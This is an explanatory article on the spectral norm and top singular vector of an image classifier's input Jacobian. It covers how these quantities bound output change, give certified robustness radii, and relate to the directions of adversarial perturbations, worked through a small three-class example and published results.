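# The spectral norm of a classifier's input Jacobian: worst-case sensitivity, the top singular vector and power iteration

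## The matrix of input gradients and its singular values

A classifier's input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its scores with respect to its input. The spectral norm of this matrix measures how much a small change in the input can change the scores. Researchers use it mainly to study robustness, meaning how much an input has to change before the classifier gets it wrong. The top singular vector is the direction in which a small input change affects the scores most. Much of the confusion about these two quantities arises because several different matrices are called the "input gradient".

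### Scores, probabilities and attacks

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as an array of 3,072 numbers (lecture slides, Stanford computer vision course CS231n, 2025). The classifier uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten classes, and predicts the class with the highest score.

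A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_c is the logit of class c. Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and the probabilities stay where they were. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when all the probability sits on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

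A much smaller classifier, with three classes (A, B and C) and two input numbers (x1 and x2), is easier to follow by hand. At one input, its logits are (1, 0.5, 0). Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, so the prediction is A, and if A is correct the loss is 0.68. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit, which here is 0.5. To change the prediction, an input change has to reduce the margin by at least 0.5.

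An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make the classifier err. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how accurate image classifiers remain under such changes. On its main CIFAR-10 track, an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range, about 3%, and the test uses AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. In April 2026, the leaderboard showed that an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a common type of image network) classified 94.78% of the untouched test pictures correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones. The best defended network of the same type scored 92.16% on untouched pictures and 67.73% on attacked ones, and the top entry of any type reached 73.71% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 53.44% under attack for the 98 defended models on that track, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50% on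 clean pictures.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that deep networks tolerate random noise fairly well. Their accuracy collapses only when someone chooses the perturbation carefully. The effect of an input change therefore depends heavily on its direction as well as its size, and describing how a function responds in every direction at once requires a matrix.

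### The Jacobian

That matrix is the Jacobian, J. It has one row per class and one column per input coordinate, and the entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit c with respect to input coordinate i. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, obtain it from a Taylor expansion. If δ is a small input change and f(x) is the vector of logits at input x, then

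f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

with an error that shrinks like the square of δ's length. Halve the step, and the error falls to about a quarter.

The Jacobian has one row for each class and one column for each input value. For CIFAR-10, where the input values are an image's colour values, it is a 10 by 3,072 matrix containing 30,720 derivatives. Each image has its own Jacobian, even though the network's weights are the same.

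For the small classifier, the Jacobian at the input in question is:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −1 |

Increasing x1 by 0.1 raises all three logits by 0.3. Increasing x2 by 0.1 doesn't change A's logit, raises B's by 0.1 and lowers C's by 0.1.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Input changes of length one form a circle around the input in the small classifier and the surface of a ball in 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10. Multiplying all of them by J gives an ellipsoid in logit space, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of its half-axes are the singular values of J, written σ1, σ2 and so on from largest to smallest.

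The longest half-axis, σ1, is the spectral norm: the most that J can stretch a vector of length one. The input direction that lands on the tip of that half-axis is the top right singular vector, v1, and the direction in which the half-axis points in logit space is the top left singular vector, u1. In symbols, Jv1 = σ1u1. The sign of v1 is arbitrary, because −v1 lands on the opposite tip, which is just as far away. The other half-axes have their own pairs of vectors. The v's are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The singular value decomposition writes the whole matrix in these terms,

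J = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + …

which amounts to a recipe for applying J to any input change: split the change into its components along the v's, multiply each component by its singular value, and add the results up along the u's.

To find the singular values by hand, start from the squared length of Jv, which is vᵀJᵀJv. Making Jv as long as possible therefore means finding the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, and σ1 is its square root. For the small classifier the first column of J has squared length 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, the second has 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and their product is 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. So

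JᵀJ = diag(27, 2)

The matrix is already diagonal, so the singular values and their input directions can be read off directly. They are σ1 = √27, about 5.20, with v1 = (1, 0), and σ2 = √2, about 1.41, with v2 = (0, 1). The circle of unit input changes becomes an ellipse in three-dimensional logit space, nearly four times as long as it is wide. Its long axis points along (1, 1, 1) and its short axis along (0, 1, −1). Input directions between v1 and v2 are stretched by an intermediate amount. For example, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) maps to (1.8, 2.6, 1.0), which has length √11, or about 3.32.

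A matrix with ten rows has at most ten non-zero singular values, so for a CIFAR-10 image, changes along at least 3,062 of the 3,072 perpendicular input directions leave every logit unchanged, to first order. This fits the observation about random noise, since nearly all of a random change lies in directions that barely affect the logits.

### Other matrices with the same name

Authors also use "input gradient" for the gradient of the loss, which is a different object. The loss is one number, so its derivatives with respect to the input form a matrix with a single row and only one non-zero singular value. The product of a row g with a unit vector v is largest when v points along g, where it equals the length of g. The spectral norm of a loss gradient is therefore its length, and its top singular vector is its direction, so the singular value decomposition adds no information. The loss gradient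 is the older object in robustness work. The survey of earlier methods in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* starts with double backpropagation, a technique Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 that penalises large derivatives of the loss.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Roth and colleagues use the same split, a gradient at the logits followed by a product with the Jacobian, to analyse attacks. In the small classifier with A as the correct class, p − y is about (−0.494, 0.307, 0.186) and the loss gradient is (0, 0.121), which points along x2, at a right angle to v1. If the correct class is B instead, the loss gradient becomes (0, −0.879), which is about seven times as long and points the opposite way. The Jacobian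 is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the label.

Differentiating the probabilities instead of the logits gives the matrix SJ, which has the same shape as J, where S = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the spectral norm of S never exceeds 1/2, where much earlier work had assumed 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the same corrected value. The spectral norm for probabilities is therefore at most half the spectral norm for logits, and it can be far less. The small classifier's probability Jacobian has rows of about (0, −0.061), (0, 0.270) and (0, −0.209), with a spectral norm of 0.35 against a bound of 2.60. The x1 column is zero because x1 changes all three logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The top singular vector is now (0, 1), where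 for the logits it was (1, 0).

Finally, a matrix can collect gradients from many inputs. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes one whose n rows are the gradients of a score at n inputs, each rescaled to length one. The top singular vector of such a matrix is a direction that many of the inputs' gradients share, so it can be used to build one perturbation for all of them. It need not be the most sensitive direction for any single input. The shape of a matrix doesn't always show which kind it is. A 10 by 3,072 matrix could hold the gradients of ten class scores at one photograph or of one score at ten photographs.

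### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

The Taylor expansion is an approximation for most functions, but for one large family of networks it is exact when the change to the input is small enough. Every hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

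At a given input, each unit is either on or off. A unit that is on multiplies its sum by 1, and a unit that is off multiplies it by 0, so the ReLUs of a whole layer act like a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, a mask. As long as no unit switches, the masks stay fixed and the network is nothing but a chain of matrix multiplications with some constants added. Roth and colleagues write the Jacobian of a network with L layers as

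J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ_1 W_1

where the W's are the weight matrices and the Φ's are the masks at that input. The constants drop out on differentiation. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, since a convolution is also a matrix multiplication, only with a special pattern of repeated weights.

All inputs that share the same masks form a region. With the earlier masks fixed, each unit's sum is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn the unit on from those that turn it off. A region is the intersection of the resulting half-spaces, so it is convex and has flat faces. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes the input space as a patchwork of such regions, with one linear map (plus a constant) in each. *REALM* (2026) notes that the change of masks between regions is the only source of nonlinearity. Inside a region,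 f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ holds exactly for δ of any length, provided that x + δ stays in the region.

A network with three hidden units is enough to produce the small classifier. Let the units compute x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 3, each followed by a ReLU, and write h1, h2 and h3 for the results. Let the logits be

- A = 3h1 − 2
- B = 3h1 + h2 − 3.5
- C = 3h1 − h2 + 2h3 − 2

At the input (1, 1), the first two units are on and the third, with a sum of −1, is off. The logits are (1, 0.5, 0), and the table above gives the Jacobian. The nearest boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 3, about 0.71 away, where the third unit switches on. The network is exactly linear for any input change shorter than that. Beyond the line, C's row of the Jacobian jumps from (3, −1) to (5, 1), which raises the spectral norm from 5.20 to about 6.67. The derivative of C does not exist on the line.

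## How the largest singular value limits the change in a classifier's output

Split an input change δ into components a1, a2, … along the right singular vectors. J multiplies each component by its own singular value, and the results lie at right angles to one another in logit space, so by Pythagoras

‖Jδ‖² = σ1²a1² + σ2²a2² + …

Put σ1 in place of every other singular value and the sum can only grow. It then equals σ1² times the squared length of δ, which gives the first-order bound:

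‖Jδ‖ ≤ σ1‖δ‖

The two sides are equal when δ lies along v1, which is the x1 direction in the small classifier. A step of 0.1 along x1 moves the logits a distance of 0.52, which is 5.20 times 0.1. The same step along x2 moves them only 0.14.

This bound concerns Jδ, the linear approximation at one input. The real change in the logits can be larger.

### From one point to a neighbourhood

The function ReLU(10(x − 0.1)) has derivative zero at x = 0, so the first-order bound there allows no change in the output. But the slope jumps to 10 once x passes 0.1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.2. Higher derivatives at x = 0 don't reveal this rise either, because they are all zero. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, a 2018 paper on provable robustness, that the size of the loss gradient at an input creates a false sense of security for this kind of reason, and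 that a guarantee needs an upper bound on the gradients all around the input.

The exact statement adds up the slopes along the way. Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ. After a fraction t of the walk, the next small piece dt changes the logits by J(x + tδ)δ dt, with the Jacobian taken at the point the walk has reached. The total is

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, and each piece is at most the local spectral norm times ‖δ‖ dt. So let L be the largest spectral norm anywhere in a ball around x. For every x + δ in the ball,

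‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

No smaller bound holds, because a small enough step along v1 from the point in the ball where the Jacobian's spectral norm is largest makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily close to L. L is therefore the local Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues state the same equality for functions with one output, and note that it requires a convex domain. The ball is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

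ReLU networks have kinks where the Jacobian doesn't exist. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) handles them with the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink is the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians in the adjoining regions. The norm of a weighted average of matrices is never larger than the largest norm among those matrices, so the kinks never raise L.

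The three-unit network behind the small classifier gives an example of the integral. Halfway along the path from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the third hidden unit switches on and C's row of the Jacobian becomes (5, 1). The first half of the path adds (1.5, 2, 1) to the logits and the second half adds (1.5, 2, 3), for a total of (3, 4, 4). The Jacobian at the start predicts (3, 4, 2), which is correct for A and B but only half the change in C.

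### A guaranteed radius

A limit on how far the logits move becomes a limit on how easily the prediction flips. Suppose the classifier predicts A and an attacker wants B. If the logits change by a vector Δ, the gap between A and B changes by Δ_A − Δ_B. This is the product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length √(1 + 1) = √2. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2‖Δ‖, which is at most √2L‖δ‖. With a margin of m, no input change shorter than

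r = m / (√2 L)

can alter the prediction. The √2 corresponds to the attacker's best split: a logit change of length 1 closes the gap fastest by lowering A by 0.71 and raising B by 0.71.

If L holds only inside a ball, the safe radius is the smaller of r and the ball's radius. The ball has to be chosen before L is calculated, and enlarging it can raise L but never lower it, so in practice people try several sizes.

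Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the √2 version in 2018, a year after Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko published a sharper one. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, relates the sharper version to the same theorem. For each rival, it divides the gap between A and that rival by the largest length that the gap's gradient reaches in the neighbourhood. The smallest result is the bound. That largest length was difficult to compute, and according to Tsuzuku and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko could give guarantees only for networks with one hidden layer.

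In the small classifier, the margin is 0.5 and L is 5.20. The network is exactly linear out to a distance of 0.71 from the input, so the Jacobian is constant within that distance. The guaranteed radius is 0.5 / (√2 × 5.20), or 0.068. The real distance to the boundary with B is 0.5, because A minus B falls by 1 for each unit of x2. The guarantee is therefore correct, but its radius is only about a seventh of the real distance.

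The bound is loose mainly because of x1. Moving along x1 raises all three logits equally, which cannot change the prediction, yet this direction sets σ1. Subtracting the average row, (3, 0), from every row of J gives the centred Jacobian, with rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The subtraction doesn't change the gaps between logits, so the proof still holds. The spectral norm drops to √2 and the radius rises to 0.25.

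The remaining factor of two arises because the √2 in the formula allows for a worst case in which A falls and B rises equally. Along x2, B rises and C falls, but A doesn't change. Half of the squared logit change is in C, which doesn't help B overtake A. The top left singular vector of the centred Jacobian, (0, 1, −1)/√2, has a dot product of exactly 1/2 with the attacker's ideal direction, (−1, 1, 0)/√2. Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise version avoids both losses here. The gradient of A minus B is (0, −1), with length 1, so the bound is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is the true distance.

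A large margin alone guarantees little. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 (a 56-layer image network) around one CIFAR-10 picture, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Since a margin can fall by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, where L is the local Lipschitz constant, L must be at least about 100 there.

### Multiplying the layer norms

For a real network, computing m takes one forward pass, but computing L exactly is NP-hard. In practice, practitioners look for an upper bound on L that is not too far above its true value.

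The oldest method comes from the paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that named adversarial examples. They treated the network as a chain of layers and multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1. The products were very large, and they offered this as a preliminary explanation of why imperceptible changes can move the scores so much. It could only be preliminary, because the product is an upper bound and the network's true Lipschitz constant could still be small.

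The three-unit network is small enough to check. Its first weight matrix has spectral norm √3 and its second about 5.34, so the product is 9.24. The largest spectral norm that its Jacobian reaches anywhere is 6.74 (in the region where x2 is negative and the third unit is on), and near (1, 1) it is 5.20. There are three reasons for the excess:

- The layers' sensitive directions don't line up. The first layer stretches most towards (1, 1, 2) in the hidden units, while the last layer responds most to a direction close to (1, 0, 0.25).
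- The product ignores the masks. Near (1, 1) the third unit is off and contributes nothing, but its weights still count.
- The product has to hold for every possible input, including inputs far from any data.

With two layers, the bound is 1.8 times too large. The excess factors multiply with depth, so if each of 30 layers contributed a factor of two, the bound would be a billion times too large.

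Tsuzuku and colleagues located the slack by comparing four quantities: the radius from layer bounds, the radius from the true global constant, the radius from the true local constant, and the smallest perturbation that an attack called DeepFool could find. In an ordinarily trained network, each quantity was larger than the one before it, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Most of the slack therefore came from the layer bounds, and little came from using a global constant instead of a local one. The 39.9 may be somewhat high, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, and a search can miss the largest.

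They then trained a network with √2cL added to every logit except the correct one, where c is the radius they wanted to guarantee. To classify an example correctly, the network therefore had to produce a margin large enough that no perturbation within that radius could change the prediction. The ratios fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. This network's median guaranteed radius was 1.02, slightly more than the 0.97 at which DeepFool typically changed the ordinary network's prediction. The looseness of layer products therefore depends heavily on the weights, and training can remove most of it.

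### Tracking which units can switch

For an already trained network, it is better to compute the bound only over the ball. In the three-unit network, a ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) keeps the first two hidden sums positive and the third between −1.71 and −0.29. No unit can switch, so the Jacobian is constant and L is exactly 5.20. With a radius of 0.9, the third sum ranges from −2.27 to 0.27. That unit's mask could then be 0 or 1, so a valid bound has to cover both cases.

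Bound propagation does this for large networks. It first computes a range for every unit's sum over the ball. Units that are certainly on or certainly off get a fixed mask. For the undecided units, Shi and colleagues enclose the possible values between the tightest valid pair of straight lines. They then carry these linear bounds backwards through the product of weights and masks to bound the norm of the whole Jacobian. If time allows, they use branch and bound, which splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for an undecided unit, bounds each case, and keeps the larger result.

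Their constants measure the largest change in any single logit per unit of the largest change in any single input value, rather than the spectral norm, so they can be compared with each other but not with the numbers above. On a toy network with 32 units per layer, the exact constant is 12.13, their bound is 12.28, and multiplying the layers' bounds gives 24.31. On a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 test images, multiplication gives 365 million, the older recursive method RecurJac gives 12.5 million, and their method gives 1.05 million in about 30 seconds.

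That is a 350-fold improvement, but the result is still useless as a certificate for this network. With this measure, the √2 becomes 2 because both logits can change by the full amount. Even a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.000005, while one step of an 8-bit colour value is 0.004.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace the undecided ReLUs that loosen the bound most with linear functions, which do not need to be enclosed, and then fine-tune the network. This tightens the bound but changes the classifier.

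*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds L for the ordinary Euclidean norm. Earlier methods did this by solving one large semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues), and the amount of computation grew quickly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani split the program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. At each layer, they calculate how far every unit's sum can move within the ball, narrow the range of slopes that the activation can take, solve the small problem, and pass a summary matrix to the next layer.

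For a 30-layer network with five inputs, multiplying the layers' norms gives 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball is 0.0015, thirteen orders of magnitude smaller. As the ball shrinks, the paper's guaranteed bound falls almost to 0.0015. In the most accurate variant, the bound drops sharply at a radius of 1/25.

The gain is smaller on a trained classifier. For a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST handwritten digits, Xu and Sivaranjani report that the average guaranteed radius at 20 sampled inputs was 6.14 times the radius given by the layer product, which was 236. They had trained the network with the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, so it was already fairly smooth. The method covers plain feedforward networks, and they leave convolutional networks for future work.

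### Sampling gradients instead

Estimating L takes much less computation than finding a guaranteed bound, but the estimate carries no guarantee. Weng and colleagues proposed the best-known method, CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It uses the pairwise form of the certificate. CLEVER draws random points in a ball around the input, computes the gradient of the gap between two classes at each, and records the largest gradient lengths. The largest recorded length is probably below the true maximum, so CLEVER fits an extreme-value distribution to the recorded maxima and takes its upper limit as the estimate. Statisticians use the same family of distributions to estimate how high a flood could get from records of past floods.

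The score is the gap divided by this estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library that implements the score, caps it at the radius of the sampled ball because the estimate may not hold outside the ball.

CLEVER is fairly accurate on networks small enough to check. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares it with a method that gives validated bounds and finds that its estimates of the constant are about 1% too low on average. But while tracking a 3,000-unit network through training, CLEVER returned a constant of about 127 at one epoch and less than 4 at all the others, and the validated method showed that the 127 was wrong.

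Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the point and calls it a soundness problem. Goodfellow's specific complaint was about gradient masking, where a network has tiny gradients at almost every input but is still easy to fool. For example, if a classifier begins by rounding its input, its output changes in steps and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER gives its highest possible score, even though a small input change that crosses a step may flip the prediction.

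Weng and colleagues answered later that year with an extension for such cases. When it computes gradients, it swaps the non-differentiable step for a smooth approximation, a trick that attackers already used against masked networks. This deals with rounding and similar preprocessing, provided that whoever runs the test knows it is there. (A rounding step isn't Lipschitz at all, so the theorem behind CLEVER never covered it.)

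It doesn't address the broader objection that random points can miss the place where the gradient is large. In the three-unit network, with a ball of radius 0.9, the steep region beyond the line x1 + x2 = 3 takes up about 6% of the disc, so a few dozen samples will probably find it. If a flat boundary lies at the same relative distance from the centre of a 3,072-dimensional ball, the part beyond it holds less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the volume. In practice, uniform samples will never land there, so a distribution fitted to them can't account for it. An attacker following gradients can still find it if there is any slope to follow. Real networks have many boundaries with a small change at each, which may be why CLEVER's estimates are often reasonable anyway.

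### Networks built to have constant 1

The other option is to choose an architecture for which L is known in advance. If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1, the product of these norms and constants is at most 1. Then m/√2 is a valid radius for any input, and computing it takes one forward pass.

Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with constant 1, but it also divides the margin by L, so the certified radius does not change. A tighter bound does increase the radius, which is why designers favour orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so misalignment between layers does not loosen the bound obtained by multiplying their spectral norms.

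Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where the constraint sits:

- In the loss: a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality. It gets close without guaranteeing anything exactly.
- In the layer: the network learns an unconstrained matrix θ and uses, for example, exp(θ − θᵀ) as its weights, which is orthogonal whatever θ is.
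- In the optimiser: the weights start out orthogonal, and each training step moves along the surface of orthogonal matrices.

ReLU works poorly with such layers because it sets negative inputs to zero, which shrinks the signal. Many designs instead use activations that preserve length, such as sorting values within small groups or taking absolute values. The loss function also has to change, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and tiny margins produces certified radii that are correct but too small to be useful. A common choice penalises any example whose margin is below √2 times the target radius. Brau and colleagues show a network with Lipschitz constant 1 that has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the CIFAR-10 picture where the ResNet-56 lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07. That radius implies a margin of only about 0.34.

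*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best published results for this family. It uses the optimiser approach. It drops convolutions because of a theorem that a single-channel convolution (with the image wrapped around at its edges) preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the picture, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. This made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters, where most earlier ones had tens of millions.

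The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the guaranteed radius is at least the stated one. Correctness has to enter separately, because a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be perfectly stable. Hu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Data | Parameters | Untouched pictures | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 | Radius 1 |
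|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated pictures | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify. The CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable to the similar 73.71% at the top of RobustBench's leaderboard. RobustBench lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, while the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table is 0.42. However, the table's figures cover every possible attack within the radius, while RobustBench's covers only the attacks it ran.

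The main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts these as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. They are more closely related than they seem because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the smoothed vote shares, after a suitable rescaling, have a Lipschitz constant of 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, regardless of the underlying network. Smoothing requires many forward passes per picture, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

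Every guarantee also depends on how accurately it is computed. Some certifiers compute layer norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which the reference code for one method certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

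### Attention has no global constant

All of this relies on layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, and attention, the central layer of a transformer, doesn't have one. Transformers are the networks behind language models and many current image classifiers. They cut the input into pieces called tokens, and an attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

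A case with three tokens shows the problem. Let each token be a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and leave out the learned matrices. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so all three weights are 1/3 and its output is 0. Now nudge the first token upwards. The weights tilt towards a and away from −a, and the output rises at a rate of

1/3 + 2a²/3

The 1/3 is the token's own weight in the average, and the rest of the rate is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. It has no upper bound over all inputs, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant to multiply with those of the other layers.

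A transformer still has a Jacobian with a finite spectral norm at each input, and its local Lipschitz constant is also finite if the tokens stay within a bounded range. However, it is hard to find a usable bound on that constant. Layer normalisation keeps the tokens bounded by rescaling each one to a standard spread, but its gain becomes very large for a token whose entries are nearly equal.

One repair makes the layer Lipschitz by scoring tokens by the negative squared distance between them instead of the dot product, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces every component with a Lipschitz substitute, including cosine similarity in place of the dot product. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and think these designs are more useful for keeping training stable. Hu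 and colleagues' LipNeXt mixes tokens with a simple operation, an idea taken from transformer-era designs, but omits attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Someone who needs a guarantee for an existing transformer is mostly left with randomised smoothing, which works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

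## What the top singular vector identifies, and when another direction does more damage

In the small classifier, v1 is the x1 direction, which changes the logits most but leaves every probability the same. A step of 0.5 along it adds 1.5 to each logit, taking them from (1, 0.5, 0) to (2.5, 2, 1.5), a distance of 2.6. The same step along x2 moves the logits only 0.71, to (1, 1, −0.5), but it ties B with A, and any further step along x2 changes the prediction from A to B.

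The dominant singular vector is the best direction for an attacker who wants to move the logits as far as possible, and in that sense Roth and colleagues are right that it determines the optimal adversarial perturbation. Most attackers want either a higher loss or a different predicted class, and each of these aims has its own best direction.

### One formula for three aims

Give each class a weight, collect the weights in a vector c, and look for the unit step δ that raises the weighted sum of the logits fastest. To first order the sum changes by cᵀJδ. This is the dot product of Jᵀc with δ, so the best step points along Jᵀc. The aims differ only in c. For the small classifier, with a step of 0.5 and a starting loss of 0.68, they give:

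| Aim | Class weights c | Best direction | Distance the logits move | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the logits | u1 = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | (1, 0) | 2.60 | 0.68 |
| Largest rise in the loss, if A is correct | p − y = (−0.49, 0.31, 0.19) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shortest route to B | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first row gives v1 because Jᵀu1 = σ1v1. For any other c, the singular value decomposition turns the formula into

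Jᵀc = σ1(u1ᵀc)v1 + σ2(u2ᵀc)v2 + …

so the best direction is a mixture of right singular vectors, and v1 is only one ingredient. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that describes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular class, as mixtures of this kind.

### Centring and the choice of sign

The top right singular vector of the small classifier's centred Jacobian is (0, 1), the direction that leads to B, so centring fixes this case completely.

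With two classes, centring always works because the two centred rows are opposites of each other. The matrix then has only one non-zero singular value, and all three aims share one direction, up to sign. With more classes, centring still removes the shift common to all logits, but the largest remaining change may involve a class that has no chance of being predicted. Suppose that C's logit were −10, and that a third input, x3, raised it by 5 per unit without affecting A or B. The centred v1 would then lie within 18 degrees of x3, because no other input changes the gaps between logits as fast. But C's logit would be 11 below A's, so C would need a step of about 2.2 to catch up, while B would still need a step of only 0.5 along x2.

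Another problem is that the sign of v1 is arbitrary. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) notes this ambiguity for the perturbations it builds. The sign matters a good deal in the small classifier. A step of 0.5 along +x2 reaches the boundary with B, but the same step along −x2 gives logits (1, 0, 0.5), which swaps the scores of B and C and leaves the loss at 0.68. In that direction, C's score doesn't equal A's until the step is 1.0 long.

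Even for the uncentred v1, the sign matters once a step leaves the linear region. In the three-unit network, moving along +x1 switches on the third hidden unit at a distance of 1, and C overtakes A at 1.5, whereas moving along −x1 never changes the prediction. The Jacobian at the starting point does not show this difference, but running the classifier on both perturbed inputs does, and the more harmful one can then be kept.

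### What pulls the loss gradient away from v1

The loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), so it follows from the formula above with c = p − y:

Jᵀ(p − y) = Σ σi [uiᵀ(p − y)] vi

The weight on each right singular vector is σi, the amount of stretching, times the overlap of p − y with ui. The overlap measures how well the resulting change lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. A direction contributes little if either factor is close to zero.

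In the small classifier, when A is the correct class, u1 is (1, 1, 1)/√3 and its overlap with p − y is zero. The overlap with u2 is 0.086, and multiplying by σ2 = 1.41 gives 0.121, the length of the loss gradient. The overlap with u1 is zero because the entries of p and the entries of y each sum to 1, so the entries of p − y sum to zero for any classifier and any label. A singular direction that raises all logits equally therefore contributes nothing to the loss gradient. For the same reason, J and the centred Jacobian give the same loss gradient.

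The angle θ between the loss gradient and the line through v1 satisfies

cos θ = σ1|u1ᵀ(p − y)| / √(Σ σi²[uiᵀ(p − y)]²)

The two directions are close when the top term in the sum outweighs the others combined. Suppose only two singular values are non-zero and the first is three times the second. If p − y overlaps equally with u1 and u2, the angle between the directions is 18 degrees. If the overlap with u1 is a tenth of the overlap with u2, the angle is 73 degrees, even though v1 is still stretched three times as much as v2.

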